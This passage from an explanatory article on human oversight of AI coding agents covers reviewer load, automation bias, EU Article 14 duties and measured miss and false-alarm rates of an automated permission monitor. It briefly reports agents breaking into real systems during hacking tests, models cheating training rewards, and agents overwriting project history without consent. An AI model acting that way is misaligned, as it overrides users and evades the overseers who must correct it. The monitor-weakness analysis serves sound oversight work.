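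A monitor also protects only the activity it covers. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published its account and linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which had been running in hacking tests. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Its models had broken into real systems during such tests.

### Lowering the review load

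When agents stop for review at checkpoints, the neglect time in the fan-out formula is the interval between checkpoints. If each agent works for 30 minutes and then needs a five-minute review, one reviewer can serve at most 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents. An eighth adds no output, because the reviewer can finish only twelve reviews an hour, each of which allows another 30 minutes of work. Without checkpoints, the eighth agent would add output, but also add to a growing backlog of unreviewed work. Reviews vary in length, so the practical number is lower than seven. With four agents, the reviewer is busy 57% of the time.

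A review load above 1 can force a stop, as it did at Anthropic. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each task that the automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required new approval for every repaired task. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, including some that let a model earn the reward by cheating.

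Reviewers who cannot read everything can choose what to read by risk. Suppose 200 items arrive a day and reviewers have time for 60. Twenty of the 200 are risky, with a 10% chance each of containing a serious fault, and the other 180 have a 1% chance each. On average, 3.8 items a day contain a serious fault.

| Which 60 items people review | Faults they can find per day | Share of all faults |
|---|---|---|
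| A random selection | 1.1 | 30% |
| All 20 risky items and 40 of the others | 2.4 | 63% |

Reviewers include the 40 ordinary items to check whether the sorting by risk is right. If they found a serious fault among them every day, instead of about twice in five days, they would know they were treating risky items as ordinary. Nobody sees the remaining 140 items, so this method works best where people can still reverse a fault when they eventually find it.

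### What Article 14 requires

European law will require some of these measures for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's article on human oversight. Providers have to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

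- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may come to rely on its output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

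These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU rushed the law through so that it would be in force before the original deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Most work by coding agents probably falls outside both groups.

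Article 14 covers the means of intervening but sets no time limit for using them and no limit on how much work one person may oversee. A stop button does not help if people need 30 minutes to decide to press it and the harm takes only five minutes. A regulator could still object to such a system, because people could hardly oversee it "effectively".

### People who approve by habit

Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants did a simulated flight task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They monitored less well than participants without the aid, because they missed events it did not flag and followed its advice even when their instruments contradicted it.

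Coding agents give people a different reason to stop checking, since they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm give coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

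| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 13.6% |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Auto mode, same commands | 89% |

The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so a person and the monitor together would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the monitor alone.

Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so real developers may be more careful. But the artificial setting does not easily explain why the testers' performance fell as prompts accumulated, and it was low even early on.

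Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the supervision. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that starts a Python program, and such a program can do almost anything.

The best reply to this objection is to ask people less often, and about things they can judge. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. An organisation can also measure its reviewers' attention as the study did, by planting harmless test cases among the real ones.

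When an agent rarely stops to ask, people need more time at each stop to recall what it was doing. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. After hours of unattended work, the alert has to explain what happened, and the agent has to wait while the person catches up.

### Errors in the monitor

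The monitor makes mistakes too, and a person who trusts it may not look for them. Developers have measured the errors in several ways:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, in an early test by Anthropic | 17% |
| The commands shown to 1,053 testers, by Anthropic | 11% |
| Artificial cases of the same overreach, by Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |
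| Hostile cases written by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements to auto mode | 7% |

The first test used the most realistic cases but the fewest, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

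A monitor that misses fewer dangerous actions usually raises more false alarms. Auto mode's first stage, a quick check, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in the first test but flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks only the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Each check delays the action by a round trip to the model, and a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt.

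Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most alarms are false when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 checked actions were dangerous, the monitor would stop about 8 of them and also 40 harmless ones, so five in six alarms would be false. People who have to look at every alarm will learn to dismiss them. Anthropic found that the staff who judged its flagged training tasks sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

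People therefore have to supervise the monitor, but this work does not grow with the number of actions the agent takes. They can test each version of the monitor on actions they already know are dangerous. In the example, a reviewer who read approved actions at random would find only about one dangerous action in every 5,900. Testing the monitor on 100 known dangerous actions would estimate its miss rate to within about 7 percentage points.

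Such tests are least effective against dangers that nobody thought to plant. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewing agent comes with no guarantees and is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic admits that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits, and that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. It recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves when auto mode is on.
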